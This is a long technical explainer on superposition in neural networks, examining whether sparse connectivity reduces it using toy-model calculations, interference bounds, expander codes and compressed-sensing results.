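# Does limiting a neuron's connections reduce superposition? Arguments from toy models and compressed sensing

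## What are superposition, interference and limited connectivity?

Superposition occurs when a layer of an artificial neural network represents more features than it has neurons. A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number, called a weight, and adds up the results. It then usually applies a nonlinear function to the sum, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A weight of zero is the same as no connection. Limited connectivity means that most weights are zero, so each neuron receives input from few others and sends output to few others.

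Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what trained networks compute by examining their internal parts. Superposition makes this harder because it leaves individual neurons without a clear meaning. Limiting each neuron's connections is one proposed remedy.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes, such as a curve in an image or the mention of a particular person in a text. The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used the third, that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. Throughout, m is the number of features and n is the number of neurons, so superposition means that m is greater than n.

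A polysemantic neuron helps represent several unrelated features. Superposition produces such neurons because, with more features (m) than neurons (n), the features cannot each have their own neuron. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, finding polysemantic neurons does not by itself show that superposition caused them.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built a very small network in which all of this is visible. Its input x is a list of m numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W, with n rows and m columns, compresses the list into n hidden units. The transpose of the same matrix, together with a bias b (one adjustable constant per feature) and a ReLU, expands it again:

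h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b so that the output x' matches the input x. The quantity to minimise is the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

The probability S controls feature sparsity, the condition that only a few features are active on any one input. Theorists usually define this as a hard limit of k active features. In the toy model, the number varies between inputs and averages m(1 − S).

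The basic result comes from a network with two hidden units and five input features of differing importance. When the inputs are dense (S = 0), the trained network stores the two most important features in perpendicular hidden directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two opposite pairs and drops the fifth. At 90% it stores all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A version of the network without the final ReLU never stores more features than it has hidden units, however sparse the inputs.

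*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why sparsity matters so much, using a simple case with two features and one hidden unit. Let each feature be 0 or 1, and active with probability p independently of the other. Set W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If at most one feature is active, both readings are exact. If both are active, they cancel, and both readings are wrongly zero. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². Storing only the first feature and always guessing zero for the second gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing the hidden unit therefore gives a lower error when 2p² < p, which means when p is below one half.

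The same reasoning fits the five-feature result. With S = 0.8, two or more of the five features are active together on about 26% of inputs. With S = 0.9, this falls to about 8%, which is low enough for the benefit of tighter packing to outweigh the interference.

Later work supports this account. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error of such networks, which corroborate some of the 2022 findings. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a rerun of the sparsity experiment with 20 hidden units, in which superposition took over at a lower sparsity when there were more features per unit. When the rerun used 20 features, each could have had its own unit, yet at 99% sparsity about 82% of them at first counted as superposed. This happened because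 rare features had received too few training updates, and longer training fixed it. Overlapping features in a trained network may therefore result from too little training rather than too few neurons.

### Reading the weight matrix

Each entry of W is one connection, from one feature to one hidden unit. Here is a pentagon solution written out, with every column scaled to length one:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
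|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Column i lists the neurons that carry feature i. Its number of nonzero entries is the feature's spread, c, which is one for feature 1 and two for the others. Row j lists the features that neuron j carries, and its number of nonzero entries is the neuron's feature-level fan-in, f. Neuron 1 carries all five features and neuron 2 carries four. Counting the nonzero entries by column or by row gives the same total, so m × c = n × f, where c and f are averages.

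Interference is the unwanted effect of one active feature on the readout of another. When the columns of W have length one, it equals the inner product of the two features' columns. The matrix WᵀW contains all of these products, with a row and a column for every feature. In the pentagon, neighbouring features have an inner product of 0.31 and the rest have −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the five readouts before the bias and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, which is correct for inactive features. The two readouts of 0.31 remain as false signals, which is why *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) singles out positive inner products as harmful.

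A negative bias can remove the false signals too, but it shrinks true values below 1. Suppose every column is stretched until its squared length is 1.45, and the bias is set to −0.45. When feature 1 has a true value of 1, its neighbours come out as 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45 = 0, and feature 1 itself comes out as 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. But a true value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 comes out as 0. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of compromise in their trained pentagons, which had slightly negative biases and longer columns to compensate.

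Some interference is unavoidable once m exceeds n. If the columns of W have length one, the diagonal entries of WᵀW are all one, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most n of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/n. The squared entries of WᵀW have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, and subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves a total squared interference of at least m(m − n)/n. For five features in two units, this bound is 7.5, which the pentagon attains. Shi and colleagues give the bound in general form.

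The solution at 80% sparsity has a much emptier matrix:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

This example shows that superposition does not require dense connections. The two neurons store four features in superposition, even though each feature has only one connection. The total squared interference is 4, which is again the minimum for four features in two neurons.

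The number of connections in the toy model can change without any change in interference. Rotating the hidden units replaces W with OW, which leaves WᵀW and hence every output unchanged, but can change how many entries of W are zero. If two features have a private neuron each, there are two connections. After a 45-degree rotation, both neurons respond to both features and there are four connections, but the features are still at right angles and do not interfere. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to show that neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition. A limit on connections would favour the unrotated version, which has fewer polysemantic neurons but the same zero interference. A fall in the number of polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence of a fall in superposition.

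The freedom to rotate disappears when each hidden unit has its own ReLU, as neurons in real networks usually do. Elhage and colleagues trained a model like this with ten features and five neurons. When inputs were fairly dense, each neuron carried one feature. When each feature was active on at most 4% of inputs, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so if every pair holds one feature, each feature connects to two neurons (c = 2) and each neuron to four features (f = 4). Counting by feature (10 × 2) or by neuron (5 × 4) gives 20 connections.

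### What a limit on connections does and does not limit

Weight sparsity means that most entries of the weight matrices are exactly zero, whatever the input. Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any one input, and a network can have it even with every connection in place. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) imposed both on small language models, but to different degrees. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, compared with 1 activation in 4. The paper classes mixture-of-experts models, which switch on only some blocks of neurons for each input, as weight-dense because nearly all their weights are nonzero.

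The difference affects which evidence is relevant. Elhage and colleagues could eliminate superposition from their toy models by penalising the activity of the hidden units, although this increased the error. Their result concerns activations and doesn't show what removing connections would do.

A neuron's physical fan-in is the number of nonzero weights into it, and its physical fan-out is the number out of it. In the toy model the inputs are the features themselves, so a hidden unit's physical fan-in equals its feature-level fan-in f. Deeper in a network, the two can differ. Suppose neuron A computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ stands for French text and x₂ for an open bracket. Neuron B, one layer up, has a single input connection, from A, with weight 1. B then computes exactly what A does, so it is just as polysemantic, with a feature-level fan-in of two despite a physical fan-in of one.

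A neuron with r input connections, each from a neuron that carries f features, may respond to as many as r × f features. For example, a neuron with three connections from neurons that carry five features each may respond to as many as fifteen.

A neuron can also need more input connections than the number of features it responds to. In the rotated pair above, one neuron holds (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the other (x₁ − x₂)/√2. A later neuron that adds the two and divides by √2 recovers x₁ alone. With only one input connection, it would have to respond to both features. A strict limit on physical fan-in can therefore keep a neuron from undoing a mixture that earlier layers have made.

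### Fewer connections, or the same connections over more neurons

Engineers can reduce the number of connections per neuron in two ways. A fixed-width limit removes connections and keeps the number of neurons. Fixed-connection widening adds neurons and keeps the total number of nonzero weights, so that each neuron gets a smaller share. Suppose a layer reads 100 inputs and the task would benefit from 400 features:

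| Layer | Neurons | Inputs per neuron | Input weights | Wanted features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Fixed-width limit | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Fixed-connection widening | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.4 |

The last two layers have the same fan-in, ten inputs per neuron, but only the wide layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. It would have 600 neurons left over, provided that ten inputs are enough to compute each feature. The narrow layer still has to share neurons between features or give up at least 300 features, and it has a tenth of the connections. Limiting connections can therefore reduce superposition in the wide layer but not in the narrow one.

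In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ask how spreading the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons affects the interference caused by features sharing neurons. They split each neuron into several and divide its inputs among them. They also note theoretical work in which features compete for connections as well as neurons, which is a reason to treat the number of connections and the number of neurons separately. In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse language models, removing weights at a fixed total size made the models easier to interpret but less capable, while enlarging the models at a fixed number of nonzero weights improved both interpretability and capability.

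Researchers can vary the number of neurons without limiting their connections. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one with 8,192, as a controlled test of how compression creates polysemantic neurons. Such an experiment measures the effects of having too few neurons, but not of having too few connections.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a common measure of superposition, the number of features per neuron, which is 2.5 for the pentagon. Widening a layer lowers this ratio even if the existing features interfere with each other as much as before. A claim that widening helps should therefore be based on measurements of the interference itself or the errors it causes.

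Whether superposition is worth having also depends on which resource is held fixed. Elhage and colleagues argue that it helps a model with a fixed number of neurons, potentially a lot, but that the fundamental constraint is the amount of arithmetic. If inactive neurons required no arithmetic, several dedicated neurons could replace a polysemantic one without increasing the total. They were thinking of mixture-of-experts models, but a similar question arises when the number of connections is fixed.

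### The two hypotheses

Limited connectivity might reduce superposition because sharing neurons between features takes many connections. A neuron shared by several features needs a connection for each of them, and a feature spread over several neurons needs a connection to each of those, so a neuron with only a few connections has little room for sharing. Gao and colleagues justify their method with a version of this argument, that a neuron that can read from and write to only a few places makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that as the limit tightens, the number of features worth storing falls towards the number of neurons, and each neuron ends up with one meaning. The copied neuron above is already a problem for this argument, which needs a limit on feature-level fan-in, because the experimenter can limit only physical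 fan-in.

The opposing hypothesis is that limiting connections makes sharing more necessary, because the same number of features would still be useful for the task and each remaining connection must serve more of them. Consider a network that must detect which two of four input features are active together. There are six possible pairs, so giving each pair its own two-input detector takes twelve input connections. A single neuron that reads all four inputs and fires only when two are active responds to every pair with just four connections. However, it cannot tell the pairs apart without help from other neurons, so using fewer connections introduces interference. Something similar may occur in the sparse models of Gao and colleagues, where some concepts remained spread over several nodes that also did other work. They suggest that a small amount of superposition across a few nodes may be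 fundamentally advantageous, but also that much wider models might eliminate it.

The five-feature toy model partly supports each side. However the pentagon is rotated, at most one of its columns can line up with a neuron, so it needs at least nine connections for its five features. The two opposite pairs need four connections for four features. If each feature may have only one connection, the fifth must share a direction with one of the other four, and the network does better by dropping it or merging it with another. Going from nine connections to four therefore loses one feature, as the first hypothesis predicts. It also raises the number of features per connection from 0.56 to 1 and the strongest overlap between two features from 0.81 to 1.

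## How does a limit on connections change how many features are worth storing?

Rearranging the identity m × c = n × f gives m/n = f/c. The number of features per neuron equals the average fan-in divided by the average spread, so a layer has superposition exactly when f is greater than c.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and each feature uses four of them. If each neuron carries eight features, the layer has 800 connections and holds 200 features. If a limit cuts the fan-in to four, the layer has 400 connections and holds 100 features, as many as it has neurons, so there is no longer any superposition.

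This is the simplest argument that limited connectivity removes superposition, and it assumes that each feature is still spread over four neurons. A network could instead respond to the limit by using fewer neurons for each feature. With a fan-in of four, it has room for 200 features if each uses two neurons and 400 if each uses one. Limiting fan-in lowers the maximum number of features, but limiting only the spread raises it. The number of features worth storing therefore depends on how much interference a smaller spread causes.

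### Fewer collisions, but larger ones

Suppose each feature picks c of the n neurons at random and gives each of them a weight of 1/√c or −1/√c, so that its column has length one. Two features then share c²/n neurons on average. Each shared neuron adds 1/c or −1/c to their inner product, with equal chances, so the mean squared inner product is

(c²/n) × (1/c²) = 1/n

The spread cancels out. Features with one connection each interfere exactly as much, by this measure, as features connected to every neuron. The difference lies in how the interference is distributed, as these figures for 100 neurons show:

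| Spread c | Pairs that share a neuron | Typical inner product of those pairs (root mean square) | Mean squared inner product, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

At a spread of four, about 85% of pairs don't interfere at all. Nearly all the rest share a single neuron and have an inner product of 0.25 or −0.25.

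Choosing the connections carefully instead of at random can reduce the mean squared interference, but not below a certain value. The lower bound on total squared interference derived earlier, m(m − n)/n, is known as the Welch bound. Dividing it by the m(m − 1) ordered pairs gives a mean of at least (m − n)/(n(m − 1)). For 200 features in 100 neurons this is 0.005, half the random value, and for 1,000 features it is 0.009, almost equal to the random value. The derivation used only the number of neurons and the length of the columns, so sparsity cannot lower the bound, wherever the zeros are.

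A sparse code can also reach the floor. A code with columns of length one does so when the rows of W are perpendicular and equally long, which makes the columns a tight frame. Opposite pairs meet this condition with one connection per feature. The *Spectral Tetris* method constructs tight frames with the fewest possible nonzero entries whenever there are at least 2n features. According to *The fundamentals of Spectral Tetris frame constructions* (2014), each column is perpendicular to all but its near neighbours in the list. With 250 features in 100 neurons, each feature can therefore interfere with at most eight others.

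Closeness to the floor is poor evidence of a good arrangement. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) extended the bound to networks that write and read features with different matrices. It found that random dense codes came within 0.05% of the floor under the best linear readout, while feature dictionaries that other researchers had extracted from trained language models were 0.6% to 20% away. If a random code is already nearly optimal on this measure, we can't use the measure to tell whether sparse connections are better or worse than dense ones.

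The size of the largest inner products is more informative, and a small spread does increase it. In *Sparsity Lower Bounds for Dimensionality Reducing Maps*, Nelson and Nguyễn (2012) considered codes with more than ten features per neuron, in which every nonzero weight is 1/√c or −1/√c, where c is the spread. They proved that at least one pair of features has an inner product of at least 1/(2c) in absolute value, which is 0.125 for a spread of four.

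Their argument starts from the average fan-in, which is above 10c when there are more than ten features per neuron. Some neuron must then carry more than 5c features with the same sign, and it adds 1/c to the inner product of every pair among them. Most of this remains after the other neurons' contributions are included, because a large group of vectors cannot all point away from each other. A limit on fan-in rules out neurons that carry so many features, but it also prevents the model from storing that many features in total.

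If all weights are positive, nothing cancels, and the best approach is to keep any two features from sharing more than one neuron. A feature with spread c occupies c(c − 1)/2 pairs of neurons, and no other feature may use any of those pairs. Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs in total, the number of features is at most

n(n − 1) / (c(c − 1))

For 100 neurons, this allows at most 4,950 features at a spread of two, 825 at four and 110 at ten. At these maximums, each neuron carries (n − 1)/(c − 1) features, which is 33 when c is four. At that same spread, a fan-in limit of eight would cap the layer at 200 features instead of 825.

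A small code with 25 neurons and 50 features meets the bound exactly. The neurons sit in a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap around, with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 4. One feature uses the neurons at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (2,2), and another uses those at (0,0), (0,2), (2,0) and (4,4). Shifting each pattern to all 25 positions gives the 50 features, and no two of them share more than one neuron. Each neuron connects to eight features, so the code has 200 connections. Every feature has an inner product of 0.25 with 28 of the others and zero with the remaining 21.

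### One connection per feature

Whether these collisions matter depends on how the network reads the features. Consider the toy model with equally important features, no bias, and inputs so sparse that two features are almost never active together. When feature i alone is active, the network makes two kinds of error. It gets the strength of feature i wrong if the column's squared length sᵢ isn't one, and it reports other features that have a positive inner product with feature i. The total loss is

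Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ)² + Σ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. Dropping a feature costs exactly 1, so a layer should store a feature only if doing so adds less than 1 to the loss.

With one connection per feature, two features of opposite sign can share a neuron at no cost, as in the earlier examples. A third feature has to take the same sign as one of them. If those two have squared lengths A and B, they contribute

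(1 − A)² + (1 − B)² + 2AB = 1 + (1 − A − B)²

This is at least 1 whatever the lengths, so the third feature only breaks even, as does each further feature in the neuron.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) show in *Emergent phases of superposition* that a toy network with rare, independent features should always use some superposition. They start with one neuron per stored feature, add a second feature of opposite sign to one of the neurons to form an opposite pair, and weigh the benefit against the harm, much as in the earlier two-feature example. With feature strengths distributed uniformly between 0 and 2, as in their paper, the benefit is greater whenever the probability that a feature is active is below 4/7.

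This is a problem for the hypothesis that limiting connections removes superposition. The partner needs only one connection and the shared neuron has a fan-in of two, so a limit would rule out this arrangement only if it reduced the fan-in to one.

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units. Over a wide range of sparsity levels, it stored about two features per hidden unit, arranged as opposite pairs.

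Denser connections can't increase the number of features that the network can store without positive inner products between their columns. Such columns must be at least 90 degrees apart, and n dimensions have room for at most 2n of them. To see why, suppose we choose one column and subtract from each of the others its component along that column. The inner products among the others stay zero or negative, and at most one of them becomes zero, the one pointing the opposite way. This step removes one dimension and at most two columns, so repeating it gives the limit of 2n. Opposite pairs reach this limit with one connection per feature.

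Other arrangements use more connections without storing more features. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, illustrate feature geometry with five features in three dimensions, three in a triangle and two in an opposite pair. The triangle and the pair do not interfere with each other, and no two features have a positive inner product. In the paper's coordinates, the matrix has seven connections for these five features. Opposite pairs would store six features in the same three neurons with six connections.

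### When denser connections start to pay

Extra connections can help only when there are more than 2n features in n neurons. The smallest case where they could help is five features in two neurons. With one connection per feature, the network stores four features as two opposite pairs and either drops the fifth or stores it without lowering the loss, which is 1 in both cases.

In a pentagon, each feature has a positive inner product with its two neighbours, equal to 0.309 times the squared length s. The loss is therefore

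5 × [(1 − s)² + 2 × (0.309s)²]

which has a minimum of about 0.80 at s = 0.84. The pentagon reduces the loss by a fifth, at the price of nine connections instead of four. If two of the five directions line up with the two neurons, and the others spread out evenly over the remaining angle, eight connections are enough but the loss is 0.93.

That advantage is easily lost. If the fifth feature is rarer than the others, dropping it adds less than 1 to the loss. Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of one feature in a trained pentagon, and the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs once that feature became rare enough. Adding a sixth feature also removes the advantage, since a regular hexagon has a loss of exactly 2, the same as storing two opposite pairs and dropping two features.

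Without a bias, larger dense codes do no better than opposite pairs in this model. Suppose a code reaches the Welch floor, with interference shared equally among the features and half of it positive. If the columns have length one, the squares of each feature's positive inner products with the others add up to Q = (m/n − 1)/2. With the best column length, the loss per feature is Q/(1 + Q). For 800 features in 100 neurons, Q is 3.5 and the total loss is 622. Opposite pairs store 200 of the features perfectly and drop the other 600, for a loss of 600. The dense code uses up to 80,000 connections, while the pairs use 200.

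### What a threshold changes

A negative bias, like the one in the earlier pentagon example, acts as a threshold. Let a be the largest positive inner product between two features when the columns have length one, and set the threshold just high enough to remove it. When a feature is active with strength x, its readout becomes s(x − a) if x is above a, and zero otherwise. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the original toy model, the best squared length is s = 1 + 1.5a/(1 − a). The loss per feature, again in units of one dropped feature, is

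¾a² + ¼a³

This formula does not depend on the number of interfering features. As long as only one feature is active at a time, using the threshold to remove a hundred inner products of 0.25 adds no more loss than removing a single one. For a feature in the 25-neuron grid code, which has 28 inner products of 0.25, a bias reduces the loss from 0.64 to 0.05. If even one inner product is 1, the formula gives a loss of 1, the same as dropping the feature. For the pentagon, the threshold cuts the total loss from 0.80 to 0.39.

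This explains why a threshold favours many small inner products over a few large ones, even when the mean square is the same. It also explains the pairs of neurons that Elhage and colleagues found when they gave the hidden units ReLUs. Opposite signs don't help there, because a hidden ReLU turns a negative signal into zero. Suppose ten features must fit into five neurons, as in their experiment, but all ten are equally important. Giving five features a neuron each and dropping the rest has a loss of 5. Giving each feature its own pair of neurons means it has an inner product of 0.5 with six other features. Without a bias, the loss is then 6, which is worse than dropping five features, but with a bias it falls to about 2.2. The second connection per feature makes superposition worthwhile here.

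When several features are active at once, their interference adds up. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for a threshold to work in the worst case, for features that are either on or off. If up to k features can be active, the readout of a feature that is off can be as high as the sum of its k largest positive inner products. If the feature is on, the other active features can lower its readout by as much as the combined size of its k − 1 most negative inner products. A threshold can separate the two cases only if these two amounts total less than the squared length of the feature's column.

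In the grid code, every inner product is either 0.25 or zero, so the condition is 0.25k < 1 and the code can handle three active features. If the weights had mixed signs, a feature could have inner products of both 0.25 and −0.25, and the condition would become 0.25(2k − 1) < 1, which allows only two. Random signs reduce the mean interference, but in the worst case they lower an active feature's readout and raise an inactive one's.

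For comparison, Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a code with the same 25 neurons and 50 features in which every inner product is 1/7 or −1/7, the smallest maximum absolute value possible for a code of this size. By their theorem for codes of this type, it too can handle at most three active features in the worst case. The grid code therefore does equally well on this test with 200 connections, compared with 1,250 for a fully dense matrix. Its mean squared interference is 75% higher, so that measure is a poor guide to how well a thresholded readout works. Both codes can often handle more than three active features when these are chosen at random.

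### Bounds for a smoother threshold

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved their bounds for a version of the toy model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. Cubing works like a soft threshold, since it turns 0.1 into 0.001 but leaves 1 unchanged. Their model has no bias, and its features are all equally important and take positive and negative values equally often.

In the limit of very sparse inputs, the cubic version penalises each inner product by its sixth power. For the random codes with 100 neurons, the average penalty works out as follows:

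| Spread c | Mean sixth power of the inner product |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.000095 |
| 10 | 0.000021 |
| 100 | 0.000015 |

Increasing the connections per feature from one to four cuts the penalty about a hundredfold. Increasing them from four to a hundred cuts it by a further factor of about six, mostly from the first few extra connections. So there is a real preference for small inner products, but a feature can benefit from it with far less than full connectivity.

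The opposite-sign pair has no advantage in this model. Because features can be negative, an inner product of −1 does as much damage as one of 1, and the cubic function removes neither. If two features share a neuron and have one connection each, they can do no better together than one feature alone. The pair's advantage therefore depends on features never being negative and on hidden units having no ReLU of their own.

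The bounds describe how much of the error a network can remove. Without superposition, or with a linear readout, the reduction is of order pn, where p is the probability that a feature is active. With cubing, and with p no greater than about 1/n³, the reduction is of order pn³. The construction behind this result stores n³ features with inner products of order 1/√n, and when n is a power of two, every entry of its matrix is nonzero. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that training would find anything so structured. Their proof also doesn't show that a sparser code would fail.

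The counting identity implies that storing m = n³ features requires an average fan-in of c × n². For 100 neurons, that is 10,000 features per neuron even if each feature has only one connection. A network with a low fan-in therefore can't get the largest benefits of superposition, however its connections are arranged.

### How the best number of features depends on fan-in

The threshold formula and the counting identity together give an estimate of how many features are worth storing. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons could use 800 equally important features, only one of which is active at a time. The features are never negative, the hidden units are linear, and every stored feature has the same spread. With a spread of one, the layer stores two features per neuron for free. With a larger spread, features share at most one neuron and a threshold removes the interference. For each fan-in limit,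 the spread with the lowest total loss is:

| Maximum fan-in | Best spread | Features stored | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 700 |
| 2 | 1 | 200 | 600 |
| 4 | 1 | 200 | 600 |
| 8 | 2 | 400 | 488 |
| 16 | 2 | 800 | 175 |
| 32 | 4 | 800 | 41 |

Tightening the limit reduces the number of features worth storing, as the first hypothesis predicts, but the number falls to one per neuron only when the fan-in is one. As the limit tightens toward that point, the layer spreads each feature over fewer neurons. At a fan-in of eight, for example, spreading each feature over four neurons would store 200 features almost perfectly, but spreading each over two stores 400 with larger errors and a lower total loss.

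The table assumes one active feature at a time, which overstates how well codes with a high fan-in work when more features are active. At a fan-in of 32 and a spread of four, each feature shares a neuron with 124 others. If ten features are active, an inactive feature collides with about 1.6 of them on average, and each collision adds 0.25 to its readout. That total is more than the threshold can remove.

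Guo and colleagues studied what happens when many features are active at once, using toy models with 10,000 equally common features and no limit on connections. With 50 features active on average, narrow networks stored some features well and ignored the rest, even though all were equally useful. Wider networks stored more features, and wide enough networks stored all of them. At every width tested, the networks stored more features than they had neurons.

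Their explanation is that dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, while interference with a stored feature increases with the number of active features and decreases with width. The width at which storing every feature becomes worthwhile grows roughly as k log(m/k), where k is the average number of active features. Their theory treats the total interference on a readout as bell-shaped random noise whose variance depends on the mean squared inner product.

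Since that mean is the same for random codes of any spread, the same theory should apply to sparse connections too, if each readout receives enough collisions for their sum to be roughly bell-shaped. The average number of collisions is k × c²/n. With 50 active features and 500 neurons, a spread of four gives 1.6 collisions and a spread of ten gives ten, so ten connections per feature should work about as well as 500. This is an extrapolation, because Guo and colleagues did not train networks with limited connections.

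Even so, storing all 10,000 features with a spread of ten would require a fan-in of 200. If a limit reduced the fan-in to 20 and the spread stayed at ten, the layer could hold only 1,000 features, a tenth of the total but still two per neuron.

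## How few connections per feature does reliable recovery need?

Most of the estimates above assume that one feature is active at a time. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, deals with several at once. It studies how to recover a list of m numbers, at most k of them nonzero, from n weighted sums of those numbers, where n is much smaller than m. In a neural network, this means recovering the feature values x from h = Wx, where each entry of h is the sum one neuron computes before any nonlinearity. As before, c is a feature's spread and f is a neuron's fan-in.

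Computers multiply by sparse matrices faster than by dense ones, so theorists have studied how few nonzero entries W can have before recovery fails. The examples below use 10,000 features, with ten active on each input.

### Recovery with dense connections

If W is dense and random, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough to recover every such list exactly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates this classical result from around 2006 in terms of features and neurons. In the example, k ln(m/k) is 69, so a small multiple of 69 neurons could hold 10,000 features. The logarithm arises because the activations have to distinguish every possible set of active features, and there are about 2¹¹¹ ways to choose ten features out of 10,000.

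The decoder picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all the lists that would produce the observed h. A computer can find this list by linear programming, a standard optimisation method, but a single layer of a network can't run such a search.

The usual proof relies on the restricted isometry property. A matrix has this property if it roughly preserves the length of every list with at most k nonzero entries:

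(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries and δ is a small constant. Two different lists that each have k nonzero entries differ in at most 2k places. If the property holds for lists with 2k nonzero entries, W can't map the difference to zero, so the two lists must produce different activations. If δ is also below √2 − 1 (about 0.41), the linear program finds the right list.

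### Why preserving lengths takes many connections

A short argument shows that this property rules out very sparse matrices. Suppose every column of W has length at least one, and W never stretches a list with k nonzero entries by more than a factor D. A column with c nonzero entries must contain one of size at least 1/√c. If there are at least k features per neuron, some neuron has k entries of that size. Now activate those k features at strength 1, with signs that make their contributions add up. The neuron's value is at least k/√c, while the list has length √k, so

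k/√c ≤ D√k, which means c ≥ k/D²

Each feature therefore needs a number of connections proportional to k. Chandar introduced this argument in 2010, and *Restricted Isometry Property for General p-Norms* (2014) generalizes it.

Nelson and Nguyễn proved a stronger bound. If the number of neurons is of the optimal order, k log(m/k), each feature must connect to a constant fraction of them, so the matrix is dense. Multiplying the number of neurons by R reduces the required number of connections per feature by a factor of only about log R.

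However, this theorem applies only when n is below m/(64 log³ m). A layer of 1,000 neurons meets that condition only with hundreds of millions of features or more. The simpler bound of k/D² does not have this condition, and it applies to the 10,000-feature example whenever there are at most 1,000 neurons.

Matrices whose nonzero weights are all equal and positive do even worse. Chandar showed in 2008 that they need on the order of k² neurons. If each nonzero weight is 1/√c and k features are active with value 1, the neurons' values add up to k√c, so their squares add up to at least k²c/n. The isometry property limits this sum of squares to at most D²k, so n must be at least kc/D². Since c is at least k/D², n must be at least k²/D⁴. The argument for n ≥ kc/D² fails when weights have mixed signs, because the contributions of different features can cancel.

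A dense matrix is not always fully connected. In *Sparsity and ℓp-Restricted Isometry*, Guruswami, Manohar and Mosheiff (2022) proved that no matrix with a constant fan-in has the isometry property when a fixed fraction of all the features can be active. But their lower bound on the fan-in of the densest rows grows only as log m.

### Recovery with sparse connections

These bounds apply to the isometry property, but recovery is possible without it. *Combining geometry and combinatorics* (Berinde, Gilbert and colleagues, 2008) proved that about log(m/k) connections per feature are enough, with a number of neurons of the same order as a dense matrix needs. In the example, ln(m/k) is about seven. Constant factors make the actual number of connections larger, but it no longer grows with k.

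Compressed sensing can use sparse matrices whose weights are all 0 or 1 and whose connections form an expander graph. If each of m features connects to c of the n neurons, this means that any set of s features, where s is at most k, connects to at least (1 − ε)cs different neurons. The number would be cs if no two features in the set shared a neuron, so ε limits the overlap. Randomly chosen connections can achieve this with c of order log(m/k)/ε and n of order k log(m/k)/ε².

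The 25-neuron grid code from earlier is a small example. Each feature has four connections, and any two features share at most one neuron. Two features therefore reach at least seven of a possible eight neurons, so ε = 1/8. Three features reach at least nine of a possible twelve, so ε = 1/4.

In a good expander, most of an active feature's neurons respond to no other active feature. Few contributions can therefore cancel, and the matrix roughly preserves the sum of absolute values:

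(1 − 2ε)c × Σ|xᵢ| ≤ Σ|hⱼ| ≤ c × Σ|xᵢ|

This is a version of the isometry property with a different measure of size. If the matrix is an expander for sets of up to 2k features and ε is below 1/6, the same linear program exactly recovers every list with k nonzero entries.

Berinde and colleagues also tested random 0–1 matrices on lists of 200 numbers, with eight connections per number. They ran 50 trials at each combination of k and n. The boundary between success and failure was close to the theoretical boundary for dense Gaussian matrices.

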